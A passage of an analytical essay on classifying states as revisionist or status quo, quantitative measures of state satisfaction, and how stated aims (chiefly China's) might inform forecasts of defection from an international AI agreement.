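**Participation** in international institutions is the easiest sign to observe. The People's Republic took over China's seat at the United Nations only in 1971, and The National Interest's *How China Sees World Order* notes that it stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for over two decades. By 2003 it had joined that treaty, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. This trend is only weak evidence that China is a status quo state, because a state may join an institution that requires little of it.

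China's record on **compliance** was more mixed. It signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but in the same decade the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over transfers of missile technology to Pakistan. An outsider could read such transfers as bad faith or as a government's failure to control its exporters. A would have the same difficulty interpreting a breach of an AI agreement by one of B's companies.

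**Attempts to change the rules** are a sign of revisionism if they would defeat an institution's purpose. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 is evidence against revisionism, because it accepted stricter terms than most existing members had. But when Johnston's article appeared, China had been a member for little more than a year and had had few chances to change the organization's rules.

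In official statements, China's leaders openly expressed a preference for redistributing power by calling for a multipolar world in which the United States would no longer predominate. Such statements are easy to make, however, and a weaker state may well want a more even distribution without planning to bring one about.

**Action towards redistribution** is the most informative test and the hardest to interpret. China increased its military spending quickly in the 1990s and fired missiles into the waters near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, but it did not build a military alliance against the United States. This evidence is consistent with a state that had no ambitions beyond Taiwan, and also with one that had wider ambitions but did not yet have the means to pursue them.

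Johnston concluded that China's behaviour in some cases suggested it was more oriented towards the status quo than sceptics thought. He was assessing a much weaker China than today's, and the tests cannot easily distinguish a contented state from Yarhi-Milo's opportunist, which wants change but waits until it has less to lose by seeking it.

Johnston's later work moved from judging whether China is revisionist overall to judging its position on each international order. In *China in a World of Orders*, Johnston (2019) argued that there are separate orders for military affairs, human rights, trade, the environment and information, and that China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. If so, a state forecasting whether a rival will keep an agreement on military AI should give more weight to the rival's conduct in arms control than to its conduct in trade.

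### Applying the tests to the leading power

Chan, Hu and He (2019), in *Discerning states' revisionist and status-quo orientations*, compared China with the United States over time, since a test of China alone cannot show whether it is unusual. Their evidence, which overlaps with Johnston's, comes from each government's announced policies, participation in international institutions and agreements, and votes in the United Nations. They concluded that the comparison challenges the conventional belief that a rising power tends to be revisionist and that the leading power is always committed to defending the order.

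Writers on power transition often warn that war becomes more likely as a revisionist China catches up with a status quo United States. Chan and colleagues object that these writers rarely compare the two countries' conduct directly to support the labels. The definitions are part of the reason. Cooley and colleagues quote Johnston's observation that power-transition theorists regard states as status quo powers if they helped to design the rules and stand to benefit from them. The United States meets that definition because of what it did in the 1940s, even if it now breaks those rules. The blog Duck of Minerva notes that the theory allows for a revisionist dominant power that attacks the rising one, though most writers cast the United States as the defender.

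Recent events also fit the assumption badly if states are judged by their participation in international institutions. According to China Observers, the United States, the leading power, has withdrawn its funding from 31 United Nations entities, and China, its challenger, has used the opening to present itself as a "stabilizing anchor" for the organisation.

If a leading state, A, calls a rival, B, revisionist because B is rising, the label adds no information. A will already have counted B's growth when it estimated how soon B could win a race, and should not count it again. B also has to forecast A's conduct, and has no reason to accept A's view of itself. Officials in A may miss this by assuming that only B needs watching.

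Two countries are enough to refute the claim that leading powers *always* defend the order, but too few to show how often such powers turn against it. Official pronouncements and United Nations votes also require fairly little sacrifice, so they are weaker evidence of what either government would do if it began to lose a lead because of an agreement.

### Two dimensions instead of one

Cooley and colleagues trace much of the confusion to Schweller's scale, which measures how much a state would sacrifice for change but not what it wants to change. A state that wants its neighbour's province and a state that wants new voting rules at an international bank could have the same score. The scale also has no clear place for a state that seeks more military power to defend the existing rules. Cooley and colleagues therefore separate a state's attitude to the distribution of military power from its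 attitude to the rest of the international order, which includes rules, alliances, territory and prestige.

| | Accepts the distribution of power | Wants to change the distribution of power |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the rest of the order | Status quo | Positionalist |
| Wants to change the rest of the order | Reformist | Revolutionary |

These are ideal types, and real states fall between them. The administration of George W. Bush, for example, wanted to revise parts of the order while preserving American predominance. Schweller's scale cannot combine these two aims, but on the grid they place the United States of those years near the reformist corner.

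States can also move across the grid. Ward describes rising states that begin by seeking higher status, are repeatedly refused it by the dominant powers, and conclude that they will never get it without much wider changes. He uses this to explain why Japan went from limited attempts to improve its position to a radical challenge before the Second World War. Cooley and his co-authors add another route, in which a state that wants only to close a military gap with a neighbour may also turn against the existing order if others use the tools of that order to stop it.

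Export controls on AI chips could turn a positionalist into a revolutionary. If B accepts the existing rules but wants more computing power, and A uses those rules to keep B behind, B may come to reject them. A would then be partly responsible for the hostility it treats as evidence of B's type.

Oriana Skylar Mastro, a political scientist at Stanford, makes a different distinction, between outcome intentions, which are what a state wants to bring about, and process intentions, which are the methods it prefers to use. *Problems with Revisionism*, published by the university's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), summarises her argument. A revolutionary power has revisionist intentions of both kinds. Mastro thinks that China, in its dealings with international institutions, has revisionist outcome intentions but not revisionist process intentions. She adds that a state's intentions vary between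 issues and even within one issue, so no single variable can describe everything it wants.

Her distinction helps predict defection, because breaking, evading or leaving an agreement is a method. A state that wants a very different world may still prefer to pursue it within the rules, and such a state would probably comply with an AI agreement. It could still do harm by exploiting a lead it had built in the meantime. Mastro similarly considers Chinese ambitions in the South China Sea detrimental to American interests even if China never uses force.

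### Whose order counts

Cooley's grid and Mastro's distinction both require an observer to know what the existing order is. Kustermans and colleagues argue that the nature of the order is disputed, and that this dispute determines which states look revisionist. In their view, a state is revisionist only if it breaks accepted rules in a way that others see as a threat to the order, so wanting more of something is not enough. No general rule forbids a state to grow richer or to spend most of its budget on its armed forces, so they see no reason to treat a military build-up as revisionist in itself.

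Some scholars sort transgressions by the kind of rule at stake. **Competitive revisionism** breaks the rules about legitimate means while accepting the usual ends. Their examples are Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 and India's nuclear test in 1998. **Creative revisionism** uses accepted means to pursue ends that others consider illegitimate, and **revolutionary revisionism** rejects the rules about both. They suggest that Vladimir Putin's Russia is revolutionary in this sense, because it has used force without an obvious claim of self-defence and has rejected both liberal democracy and the equal sovereignty of states.

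Whether a state counts as revisionist depends on how one understands the international order. In what scholars call a pluralist order, states respect one another's sovereignty and arrange their domestic affairs as they like. In a liberal order, states also expect one another to become democratic. A government that promotes democracy abroad therefore upholds a liberal order but disrupts a pluralist one. Kustermans and his co-authors suggest that, from a Chinese or Russian perspective, Norway and Canada are the true revisionists.

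*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) calls China a status quo power with limited aims that concern its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. Even this careful description is open to dispute, because the governments in Beijing and Taipei could agree on everything China has done and still disagree about whether to call it a status quo power. Beijing counts Taiwan as part of its territory, so it can present unification as a defence of its borders, while Taipei would see the forcible loss of its self-rule as a drastic change to the status quo.

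China also shows how much the schemes differ. The entries below draw on its military build-up, its work within international institutions, and a report that, according to China Observers, presents the subordination of political freedoms to state authority as a universal model. Only the Mastro entry gives a scholar's own verdict, and the others apply each scheme to this evidence.

| Scheme | What decides the label | China's place |
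|---|---|---|
| Schweller | How much it would pay for change | A revisionist of moderate intensity |
| Cooley and colleagues | Its attitudes to military power and to the rest of the order | Positionalist, and closer to revolutionary the more it also wants new rules |
| Mastro | Its ends and its methods, issue by issue | Revisionist in ends but not in methods, within international institutions |
| Kustermans and colleagues | Whether others see a threatening breach of accepted ends or means | Creative revisionist in a liberal order, but largely status quo in a pluralist one |

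China's military build-up is the main reason to place it away from the status quo corner of Cooley's grid, but Kustermans and his co-authors do not count it as revisionist at all. The same disagreement arises in an AI race. A state that builds huge data centres to overtake the leader is a positionalist, since it wants a different distribution of power, but it breaks no accepted rule by building them. If it then signs an agreement that caps the size of data centres, building ones that large becomes a transgression.

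Kustermans and his co-authors anticipate the objection that this makes revisionism a matter of opinion. They recommend studying who calls whom a revisionist, which rules the accusers have in mind, and how many others agree. NATO governments, for instance, depict Russia as a revolutionary revisionist, but many non-Western commentators on the invasion of Ukraine do not. Researchers can then use evidence to establish how widely a view of the rules is shared. A could use their findings to estimate how much support it would get if it accused B of cheating, but not to predict whether B would cheat.

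Another reply is to define the order by what most states support, as Johnston implies when he refers to rules that most other states support. But the powers that consider themselves defenders of the order do not always have majority support. The Diplomat's *In Global Battle for Hearts and Minds, China and Russia Have Edge* (2023) calls China and Russia revisionist and the United States the defender of the status quo, then reports that 30 years of General Assembly votes show China and Russia winning far more support for their positions. If the majority defines the order, these votes undermine the article's labels.

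A can judge whether B will keep one agreement without a theory of world order, because the text supplies the rules and both sides have accepted it. This removes much of the difficulty, but governments also dispute what texts mean. Kustermans and his co-authors describe "sovereign play", in which a state reads the rules as loosely as it can without openly breaking them. They count it as status quo conduct and note that powerful states tend to claim this freedom for themselves while denying it to weaker ones. A should therefore expect even a great power that is fully content with the existing order to exploit an ambiguous word such as "deploy".

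### What the label predicts

A state can dislike much of the international order and still benefit from one of its agreements. In December 2017 the Trump administration's National Security Strategy named China as a revisionist power. Five months later the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, while China stayed in it. The National Interest had earlier noted that China supported the negotiations, complied with the sanctions that led to the deal, and backed several rounds of sanctions against North Korea. It suggested that China had made a calculation about the spread of nuclear weapons as its own power grew.

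A state can also be correctly labelled revisionist when it has not defected. India's nuclear test in 1998 defied a norm that most states had accepted, and other governments treated it as a transgression, but India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so broke no promise under it. Kustermans and his co-authors classed the test as competitive revisionism. They put Japan's invasion of Manchuria in the same category, although Japan did break an agreement, having signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact against war three years earlier.

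A label becomes more useful when A knows what B wants to change and what the agreement would preserve. Suppose an agreement caps the size of training runs and so freezes A's lead. Over its lifetime, a reformist might have a 15% chance of defecting, a positionalist 45% and a revolutionary 60%. (These numbers are invented.) If A knows only that B is some kind of revisionist and thinks the three equally likely, its estimate is

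(15% + 45% + 60%) / 3 = 40%.

Suppose the agreement instead shares chips and research until B catches up, but gives the existing powers permanent control of the inspectorate. The positionalist gets the power it wanted, and its chance of defecting might fall to 15%. The reformist objects to this kind of privilege, and its chance might rise to 45%. The average is still 40%, so an observer with only the general label would make the same forecast for both agreements, even though the positionalist is a third as likely to defect under this one.

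The status quo label has the same weakness. Suppose A leads in AI and is content with both its lead and the rules of an agreement. While the agreement preserves its lead, A has good reason to keep it. If B then catches up by permitted means, A must either accept the loss of its lead or abandon the agreement to protect its position. If A cares more about its rank than about the rules, it might defect to prevent that change, and B would have had no warning from A's classification as a status quo power.

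These problems grow with the length of the agreement. Mastro thinks that outsiders can learn a good deal about a state's current intentions but less about its future ones, which the state has yet to form. The United States accepted the Iran agreement under Barack Obama in 2015 and left it under his successor in 2018. It was the leading power throughout, so Iran could not have used a label based on rank to predict which policy it would follow.

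## Measuring a state's satisfaction with numbers

Applying Johnston's checklist takes a country expert, and Chan, Hu and He needed a whole article to compare two powers. To find out whether dissatisfied states cause more conflict, researchers need a score for every state in every year. Most of their scores measure how closely a state's foreign policy matches that of the leading power. Researchers who use these scores assume that a state is content with the order the leader built if it has the same allies as the leader or votes the same way. Other researchers look at a government's conduct, such as where its leaders travel and how it treats international organisations.

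### Alliance portfolios

Alliances have the longest record, going back to 1816. Researchers score each of a state's relationships: 0 for no alliance, 1 for an entente (usually a promise to consult in a crisis), 2 for a neutrality or non-aggression pact and 3 for a defence pact. The full list of scores is called the state's alliance portfolio.

In 1975 the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita proposed comparing portfolios with Kendall's tau-b, a statistic for how similarly two lists rank the same items. To compare states X and Y, a researcher takes every possible pair of other states. A pair is concordant if X and Y both have the stronger tie to the same member of it, and discordant if they have the stronger tie to different members. Then

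τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T_X)(N − T_Y)),

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, N is the number of all pairs, and T_X and T_Y are the numbers of pairs that X and Y rank equally. The result lies between −1 and 1. To measure X's satisfaction, the researcher lets Y be the leading power, which since 1945 has meant the United States.

In 1999 Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter objected that two states can rank their ties alike without having the same ties, as Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, explains. Suppose X's ties to five other states are (1,1,1,0,0) and Y's are (3,3,3,0,0). Tau-b is 1, its maximum, although X has only promised to consult three states that Y has promised to defend. Signorino and Ritter's alternative, the S-score, adds up the differences:

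S = 1 − 2·Σ|x − y| / Σd_max.

Here d_max is the largest possible difference on each tie, which is 3. S is 1 for identical portfolios and −1 for portfolios that differ as much as possible. For the portfolios (3,0,0,1,0) and (3,3,3,1,0), the differences are 0, 3, 3, 0 and 0, so

S = 1 − 2 × 6/15 = 0.2.

The first example also gives 0.2, because its differences also add up to 6. S therefore treats two states with the same partners, but commitments of different strength, like two states of which one has defence pacts that the other lacks entirely. (In real data each portfolio also includes the state itself, which counts as a defence pact.)

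A bigger problem is that S counts a shared absence of alliance as agreement, and most states have no alliance with most others. *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) reproduces Signorino and Ritter's calculation for Germany and Russia in 1914, which gives an S of 0.4 even though the two were about to go to war. Of the 20 European states in the calculation, 13 had no alliance with either power, so S counts Germany and Russia as agreeing about Belgium, Spain, Albania and ten others. Weighting each state by its military and industrial capability lowers S to −0.46, which looks more plausible, but it discards most of the data. According to Häge, the five largest powers would account for more than half of the result in 1985.

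Häge prefers to correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce, using

agreement = 1 − (observed difference / difference expected by chance).

Suppose two states each have alliances with 20% of the others and no ally in common. They differ on 40% of their ties, the most they can, but their S score is still mildly friendly, at 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If each had picked its allies at random, they would have differed on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of ties, so the score corrected for chance is 1 − 0.40/0.32 = −0.25. Cohen's kappa calculates the chance figure from each state's own rate of forming alliances, and Scott's pi from the average of the two rates. Measured by S, Britain's interests were closer to China's than to America's throughout the Cold War, whereas kappa and pi place Britain close to the United States and France and mostly at odds with China and the Soviet Union.

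If alliances are a poor sign of shared interests, no formula can correct for that. Only about 35% of the alliances in a standard dataset include a promise of defence, while 56% include a promise not to attack, which states often exchange because they distrust each other. On the usual scale, Russia's 2018 treaty with Belize and its 2001 treaty with China would both score 2. *Some Comments* concludes that researchers use alliances mainly because the data exist, and that they should record only whether a tie is present and then calculate kappa.

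### Votes at the United Nations

Nearly every state votes in the UN General Assembly, and there are new votes every year. The simplest measure is the share of votes on which two states agree, but that share also depends on which issues come to a vote. Suppose A and B agree on eight of ten resolutions. The next year the same ten return, along with ten new ones about a war on which A and B take opposite sides. Their agreement falls from 80% to 40%, although neither has changed its position.

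Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, avoid this with a model that gives each state a position, or ideal point, for every year from 1946 to 2012. The positions lie on one line, which the three interpret as a state's attitude to the liberal order led by the United States. In an ordinal model of this kind, a state's support for a resolution is

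support = βθ + ε,

where θ is the state's position that year, β is how strongly the resolution divides the two ends of the line, and ε is random noise. The state votes yes if its support is above an upper cutpoint, no if it is below a lower one, and abstains in between. With β = 1, cutpoints at 0.5 and −0.5, and standard normal noise, a state at θ = 1 would vote yes 69% of the time, abstain 24% of the time and vote no 7% of the time.

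The Assembly votes on some identically worded resolutions year after year. The model can hold these resolutions' β and cutpoints fixed, so if a state starts voting differently on them, its position must have moved. Good Authority's *The world isn't moving away from the U.S* compares the repeated resolutions to glue that holds the years together. In the example above, A and B would keep the same positions in both years, and the model would attribute the new disagreements to the new resolutions.

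The estimated American position moved a long way in 2025, a change that Good Authority calls dramatic. Stallard's *Xi and Putin vie to exploit the second Trump age* reports that in February 2025 the United States joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in voting against a Ukrainian resolution that called for an end to the war, while China abstained. Good Authority also lists American votes against resolutions on rural poverty and on a "democratic and equitable international order". China has long been far from the United States on this line, and much closer to most developing countries.

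Semafor's *Global powers pivot toward China, report shows* (2026) describes a Focaldata analysis of votes and opinion surveys in which European powers align less with the United States and fast-growing economies vote more with China. Agreement rates alone cannot show which country changed its position. If the ideal-point estimates are right, much of the new distance comes from the United States changing its own votes.

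State positions estimated from UN votes are hard to read as a measure of satisfaction. The United States sits at one end of the scale, so if it votes against nearly everything, the model may move it further toward that end. It would then look like a stronger supporter of the liberal order even while voting against resolutions about international order. Bailey and Voeten (2018) point out in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* that earlier models of this kind allowed only one dimension, which is part of the problem.

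Votes also cost little, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind anyone. Some governments skip awkward votes, and researchers usually leave the absences out.

### Where leaders travel

Foreign visits are scarcer than votes because a president can make only a limited number of trips a year. *Is China a Status Quo or Revisionist State?* (Kastner and Saunders, 2012) applies this idea to China by compiling its top leaders' foreign trips from 1998 to 2008. It argues that a challenger has reason to court governments that share its grievances against the leading power, while a contented state has more reason to visit large economies and the leading power's allies.

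Chinese leaders' trips looked more like those of a status quo power, with some important exceptions, such as the leaders' willingness to visit rogue states. The study explains where the leaders go, so it does not estimate how much a change in travel raises the risk of conflict.

Travel also follows routines that have little to do with satisfaction. China's presidents visited Russia 11 times between 1998 and 2020 and Kazakhstan 10 times, far more than any other country. Both countries belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body, and from 2003 to 2019 the Chinese president paid a state visit to whichever other member was hosting its annual summit. Counting these visits could make China appear to be building a rival bloc, so an analyst would have to subtract them before drawing conclusions from the rest.

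### Conduct towards international organisations

Dory (2020) objects in *Satisfaction and State (Mis)behavior* that alliance measures can never show the leading power as dissatisfied. Researchers score every state by its similarity to the United States, so the United States gets a perfect 1 whatever it does. Other states' scores hardly change either, except when an alliance system collapses. Russia's tau-b score jumped around 1990 from hostile to nearly as friendly as Britain's, then fell back to near neutral by 1995.

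Dory's own measure comes from a database in which software codes news reports by who did what to whom. Each act has a score on the Goldstein scale, from −10 for a declaration of war to 10 for an alliance. Praise scores 3.4 and an arrest −5. Dory averages the scores of each government's acts towards the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization for each year from 1995 to 2015. The American score now varies, mostly between 0 and 5, and other states sometimes score higher. North Korea averages −0.64 over 1,610 acts.

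The news reports have large gaps. They include no Russian act towards the World Bank in the whole period, although Russia is a member. A plea for help can also count as a sign of satisfaction on the scale. On 1 January 2003 Iraq appealed to the United Nations to prevent an American invasion, and the appeal scores 3.5, slightly more than praise does.

Dory also looked at what the five BRICS countries did before they founded their own development bank as an alternative to the World Bank. Their satisfaction with the economic organisations generally fell from 2008, except in South Africa. This is the closest his data come to predicting that states will turn away from an institution, but he concedes the 2008 financial crisis may explain the new bank instead.

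### Do dissatisfied states start more conflicts?

Power transition theorists expect dissatisfied states to start more conflicts, though some argue that satisfied powers may strike first to protect the order. Dory tested both ideas on 126,653 observations of pairs of states between 1995 and 2008. In 271 of them, one state began a militarised dispute by threatening, displaying or using force against the other. He summed the two states' satisfaction scores and controlled for relative power, economic growth, democracy, trade and defence pacts. He then repeated the analysis with tau-b and with S.

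| Measure of the pair's satisfaction | Effect of a one-point rise on the odds of a dispute | AIC (lower means a better fit) |
|---|---|---|
| Dory's measure | × 0.89 | 1287.7 |
| Tau-b | × 15.8 | 1268.5 |
| S | × 3.4 | 1279.8 |

A pair's total on tau-b and S can only range from −2 to 2, so one point means much more than it does on Dory's measure, and the effect sizes are not comparable. The directions conflict, with satisfied pairs having fewer disputes on Dory's measure but more on the other two. Dory treats his result as support for the theory that dissatisfied states start conflicts, but tau-b and S fit the data better.

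One possible reason is that alliance measures partly reflect membership in American coalitions. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, many close allies of the United States simultaneously entered a dispute with the same country. Tau-b also overlaps heavily with the control for defence pacts. Adding tau-b changes the estimated effect of these pacts from strongly positive to slightly negative, which suggests that the model cannot separate the two.

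The effect Dory found is modest over the range in which most states fall. Without the controls, the chance of a dispute drops from 1.2% for a pair with a total score of −20 to 0.008% for a pair at +20. (His text misplaces the percentage signs, making these probabilities a hundred times too small.) Hardly any pair is near either extreme, and moving from 0 to 8 lowers the chance only from 0.10% to 0.04%. He also expected disputes to be more likely when one state was much more satisfied than the other, but found no significant effect. Satisfaction did seem to affect escalation. Each extra point lowered the odds of war by about 23%, though this estimate comes from only 42 cases of war.

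The choice of formula matters for UN votes too. Häge reran Erik Gartzke's 2007 study of the causes of war, using about 158,000 observations of pairs of states. When he measured voting similarity with S, states that voted more alike were significantly *more* likely to go to war, and a rise of 0.5 in S multiplied the odds by between 3 and 6, depending on the version. Including S also reversed one of Gartzke's main conclusions, that democracy has no effect on war once economic factors are taken into account. When Häge used kappa on the same votes, the effect of similarity on war was almost exactly zero, so a forecaster relying on S would have drawn a confident conclusion from a flaw in the formula.

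### Using the scores in a contest over AI

These studies predict whether states will threaten or use force. A government that secretly trains a forbidden AI system does neither, so nobody knows whether the same scores would predict that it will break an agreement.

Suppose A uses Dory's estimate anyway, and B's conduct towards international organisations worsens enough to lower the pair's total score by four points. By that estimate, the odds of a dispute rise by a factor of about 1.6. If the same factor applied to defection, a prior of 20% would rise to 29%. A would be unwise to raise it further, because the estimate comes from a different kind of event and mostly from states with no advanced AI industry.

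The alliance measures cannot help forecast American conduct, because the American score never changes. They also cannot cover AI companies, which have no alliances.

UN votes have little to do with AI so far. The General Assembly holds a roll call only when members cannot agree, which happens on about 90 resolutions a year, according to *Two Ways Trump May Attack the UN*, from the University of California research institute IGCC. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both without a vote, so neither affects any state's ideal point. The United States does vote against the majority on Israel and nuclear weapons, among other subjects. Its votes on nuclear weapons may be some guide to its attitude to arms control, but a score that combines them with votes on Israel is a worse guide.

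Dory's method would be the easiest to adapt, because A can apply it to a different organisation. Under an AI agreement, A could score B on whether it pays its share of the inspectorate's budget, admits inspectors on time and takes its complaints to the agreed tribunal. Dory expects dissatisfied states to protest inside organisations, withhold money or set up rival bodies before they resort to force. A government preparing to leave the agreement openly might take the same steps first, though one cheating in secret would not.

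A would also have to avoid simple averages. If B praises the inspectorate 20 times, scored at 3.4 each, and refuses one inspection, scored at −5, its average score is still 3.0.

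## What stated goals reveal

Alliances, votes and visits are indirect evidence of what a government wants. A could also read what B's leaders say they want, but a government that planned to exploit an agreement would have good reason to sound friendly. Many analysts therefore prefer to count weapons. Scobell and He (2026) complain that people in the American debate about China obsess over its capabilities and neglect what Beijing intends to do with them, however large or small they think the threat is.

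### When words carry information

Cheap talk, which requires no sacrifice from an honest speaker or a liar, can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead. If B tells A's inspectors which airport to fly to, they can believe it, since neither side gains if they land at the wrong one. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed formally that such talk can convey more when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer.

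A promise to hold back from a race is a harder case, even when both sides would prefer mutual restraint. Take the trust dilemma with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. If A believes B's promise and holds back, B does better by keeping its word, which gets it 4, than by breaking it, which gets it 3. But if B doubts A and has already decided to race, it still wants A to hold back, because racing alone is worth 3 and racing together only 2. B would make the same promise in either case, so A learns nothing about B's plans from it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990. It applies whenever T is larger than P, and few AI developers would prefer a rival that races to one that holds back.

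A public promise can make B more reliable, even if it reveals nothing about B's type, when B's leaders would be punished for breaking it. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who make a public threat and then back down are punished at home, and public promises may work the same way. Suppose B's leaders would lose 1 if they promised restraint and then raced. If their public punishes them only when A has kept its side, T falls to 2, and the confidence in A that B needs before it holds back drops from 67% to 50%. If the public punishes them whatever A does, P also falls to 1, and the threshold drops to 33%.

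The audience also matters. Leaders who lie to their own officials undermine their own plans, because officials act on what they hear. If B's president tells the industry ministry that B doesn't intend to compete in AI, the ministry will order fewer chips. Lying to foreigners doesn't carry this risk. Mass propaganda falls in between, since citizens seldom act on it directly but may remember it when the policy changes.

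### Reading China's aims from its rhetoric

Kang and colleagues concluded, largely from what China's leaders say, that China is a status quo power with limited aims. They were arguing against the view, common to both American parties, that China has broader ambitions. Elbridge Colby, a senior defence official under Trump, has written that if China controlled Taiwan, it could target the Philippines or Vietnam next. Rush Doshi, who helped design Joe Biden's China policy, believes that Beijing has a long-term strategy to displace the United States as world leader.

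The three political scientists collected about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. Because some Chinese statements have more authority than others, they concentrated on speeches by Xi and other senior officials, the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, and *Qiushi*, the magazine where the party sets out its policies. They used software to track how the language changed over time, especially three phrases.

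The first is "struggle", which foreign readers often take as a sign of belligerence. The three found that the word overwhelmingly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty, according to a review that the China podcast Sinica published alongside an interview with them.

In *What China Doesn't Want*, an essay for a wider readership, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) call **"the rise of the East and the decline of the West"** a description of how Beijing sees the balance of power, not an ambition, though it sounds more like a programme for replacing the United States. They found it in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. Xi often follows it, they add, by saying that China has **"no intention" of replacing the United States**, which is the third phrase.

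They also analysed the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States, and found that cooperation was the dominant theme. A close reading of 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers found no wish to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone. Xi did not call for global leadership even in his 2021 speech on the party's centenary, an obvious occasion to announce a grander ambition.

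The aims that Chinese leaders state are old. Kang and colleagues quote a Qing dynasty negotiator who insisted in 1895 that Taiwan could not be ceded, and Mao Zedong, who ruled out compromise over it in 1958. They infer that China's aims have not grown with its power. Some of their evidence is about conduct, which is harder to fake than statements. China settled its land border with Vietnam by treaty, and it makes no claim to almost four million square kilometres of former Qing territory in countries such as Mongolia and Russia.

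They expected the objection that all this is cheap talk. Part of their answer is that the Chinese government teaches the same message in primary schools, so whether or not the leaders are sincere, it is what they want their citizens to believe. Pekingnology, a newsletter that reprinted the article's introduction, adds that a government will suffer politically if it visibly contradicts a story it has taught to 1.4 billion people, which is Fearon's mechanism applied to a curriculum.

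### The critics

*International Security*, which published the study, printed four letters about it in summer 2026, with a reply from Kang, Wong and Chan. The letters were from Doshi, from Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, from Jamie Gruffydd-Jones, and from Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou.

Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, welcomes the challenge to the consensus but objects that the data show what China *says* it wants. He points out that the three admit they cannot know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric. In his view, the argument about schools does not settle this, because a government may teach its people something it does not believe. He is right about belief, but Pekingnology's version survives his objection, because abandoning a story could still hurt the leaders even if they privately think it is false.

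Ghiselli and Hall criticize the counting, warning in the joint *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) that a search for "the United States" misses the euphemisms with which Beijing usually attacks it. When Xi accused Western countries "led by the United States" of containing China in March 2023, foreign journalists treated it as news because he so seldom names the country in such a context. Suppose Xi makes 100 friendly and 100 hostile references to the United States, and names it in 90 of the friendly ones but only 20 of the hostile ones. A researcher who searches for the name would find that 82% of the references are friendly.

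The count of 32 articles has a similar weakness. China Leadership Monitor's *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* reports that many Chinese sources connect the slogan about the rising East with another, "great changes unseen in a century", whose use rose sharply after December 2017. A reader who counts only one of the two slogans will underestimate how often Chinese officials discuss American decline. Scholars also disagree about whether Xi has used the first slogan. *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* found no publicly available source that directly quoted him using it unambiguously. Kang and his co-authors, however, say that he has invoked it since 2021, and Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Recognize and Understand Great Changes of a Century* also attributes it to him.

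The history of the "great changes" slogan also suggests that China's stated aims may not be stable. According to an account in China Leadership Monitor, the slogan largely disappeared from official language while the United States still looked formidable, then became more common in 2017. If that is right, what Chinese officials say depends partly on how strong they think the United States is, so a friendly statement made when China was relatively weak is a poor guide to its aims once it is stronger.

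In a letter quoted by T.wai (2026), the Turin institute where he is a fellow, Ghiselli argues that Beijing has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have not changed. He cites its clashes with neighbours as evidence. Similarly, B might have the same goals as 20 years ago and break an agreement now only because it has become strong enough to take the risk.

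The aims may also be more ambiguous than Kang and his co-authors claim. They rely on a 2011 Chinese white paper that listed the country's "core interests", including sovereignty, territorial integrity and development. But Zeng, Xiao and Breslin (2015), in *Securing China's core interests*, thought the scope of the term was still open to question. A government can expand its aims without changing how it states them if the wording is vague enough.

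Doshi complains that the study's selection of evidence makes it easy to mistake missing evidence of ambition for evidence that there is none, according to Minran Liu's summary in *We want to know what China wants* (Pearls and Irritations). Critics have in turn accused Doshi of reading too much into the evidence. A Lawfare review of his book notes that he cites Xi's remark about China "moving closer toward the world's center stage", and objects that such statements do not show a wish to be the sole superpower.

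### Whether larger aims would change the words

Deciding between them requires asking how China's leaders would talk if they did want to dominate. A commenter on the Pekingnology article suspected that they would sound much the same. He noted that earlier powers spoke of protecting trade or recovering lost territory before they expanded, and that Imperial Japan presented its conquests as a "co-prosperity sphere" against Western imperialism.

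Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of rising powers with limited aims would deny wanting to replace the leading power, and so would 85% of those with unlimited aims. The likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.95, or 0.89. If A put the chance of unlimited aims at 20%, hearing the denial should lower it only to 18%. Now suppose 15% of powers with unlimited aims and 5% of those with limited aims would openly claim world leadership. That claim has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise A's estimate from 20% to 43%.

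Pekingnology complains that Western analysts believe China's hawkish statements and dismiss its peaceful ones, and asks what principle could justify this. One is that a statement is stronger evidence when a speaker with the opposite intention would have avoided it. Reassurance is weak evidence by this standard, because nearly everyone benefits from offering it, whatever they intend. The state broadcaster CGTN's *U.S. study challenges Washington's view of China's rise* (2025) publicised the study's conclusions to English-speaking audiences, which suggests that Beijing finds them useful abroad, though it doesn't make them wrong. Hawkish statements can be weak evidence too, because leaders also talk tough to please nationalists at home.

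Articles in a party newspaper all follow one party line, so they are good evidence of what that line is. But after the first few hundred, the next thousand add little independent evidence about what the leaders want, so the sample's large size matters less than it seems to.

Nazi Germany offers a historical test of the schoolroom argument. Speaking privately to German journalists on 10 November 1938, Hitler said that circumstances had forced him to talk almost only of peace for years. He worried that Germans might conclude that the regime wanted peace at any price, and told the press to begin preparing them for the use of force. Germany invaded Poland less than ten months later. His peaceful message at home had therefore become an obstacle, consistent with Pekingnology's argument, but a government that controlled its press could remove it within a year. A change in what B teaches its own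 citizens would be the useful sign for A, because it might come before a change in policy.

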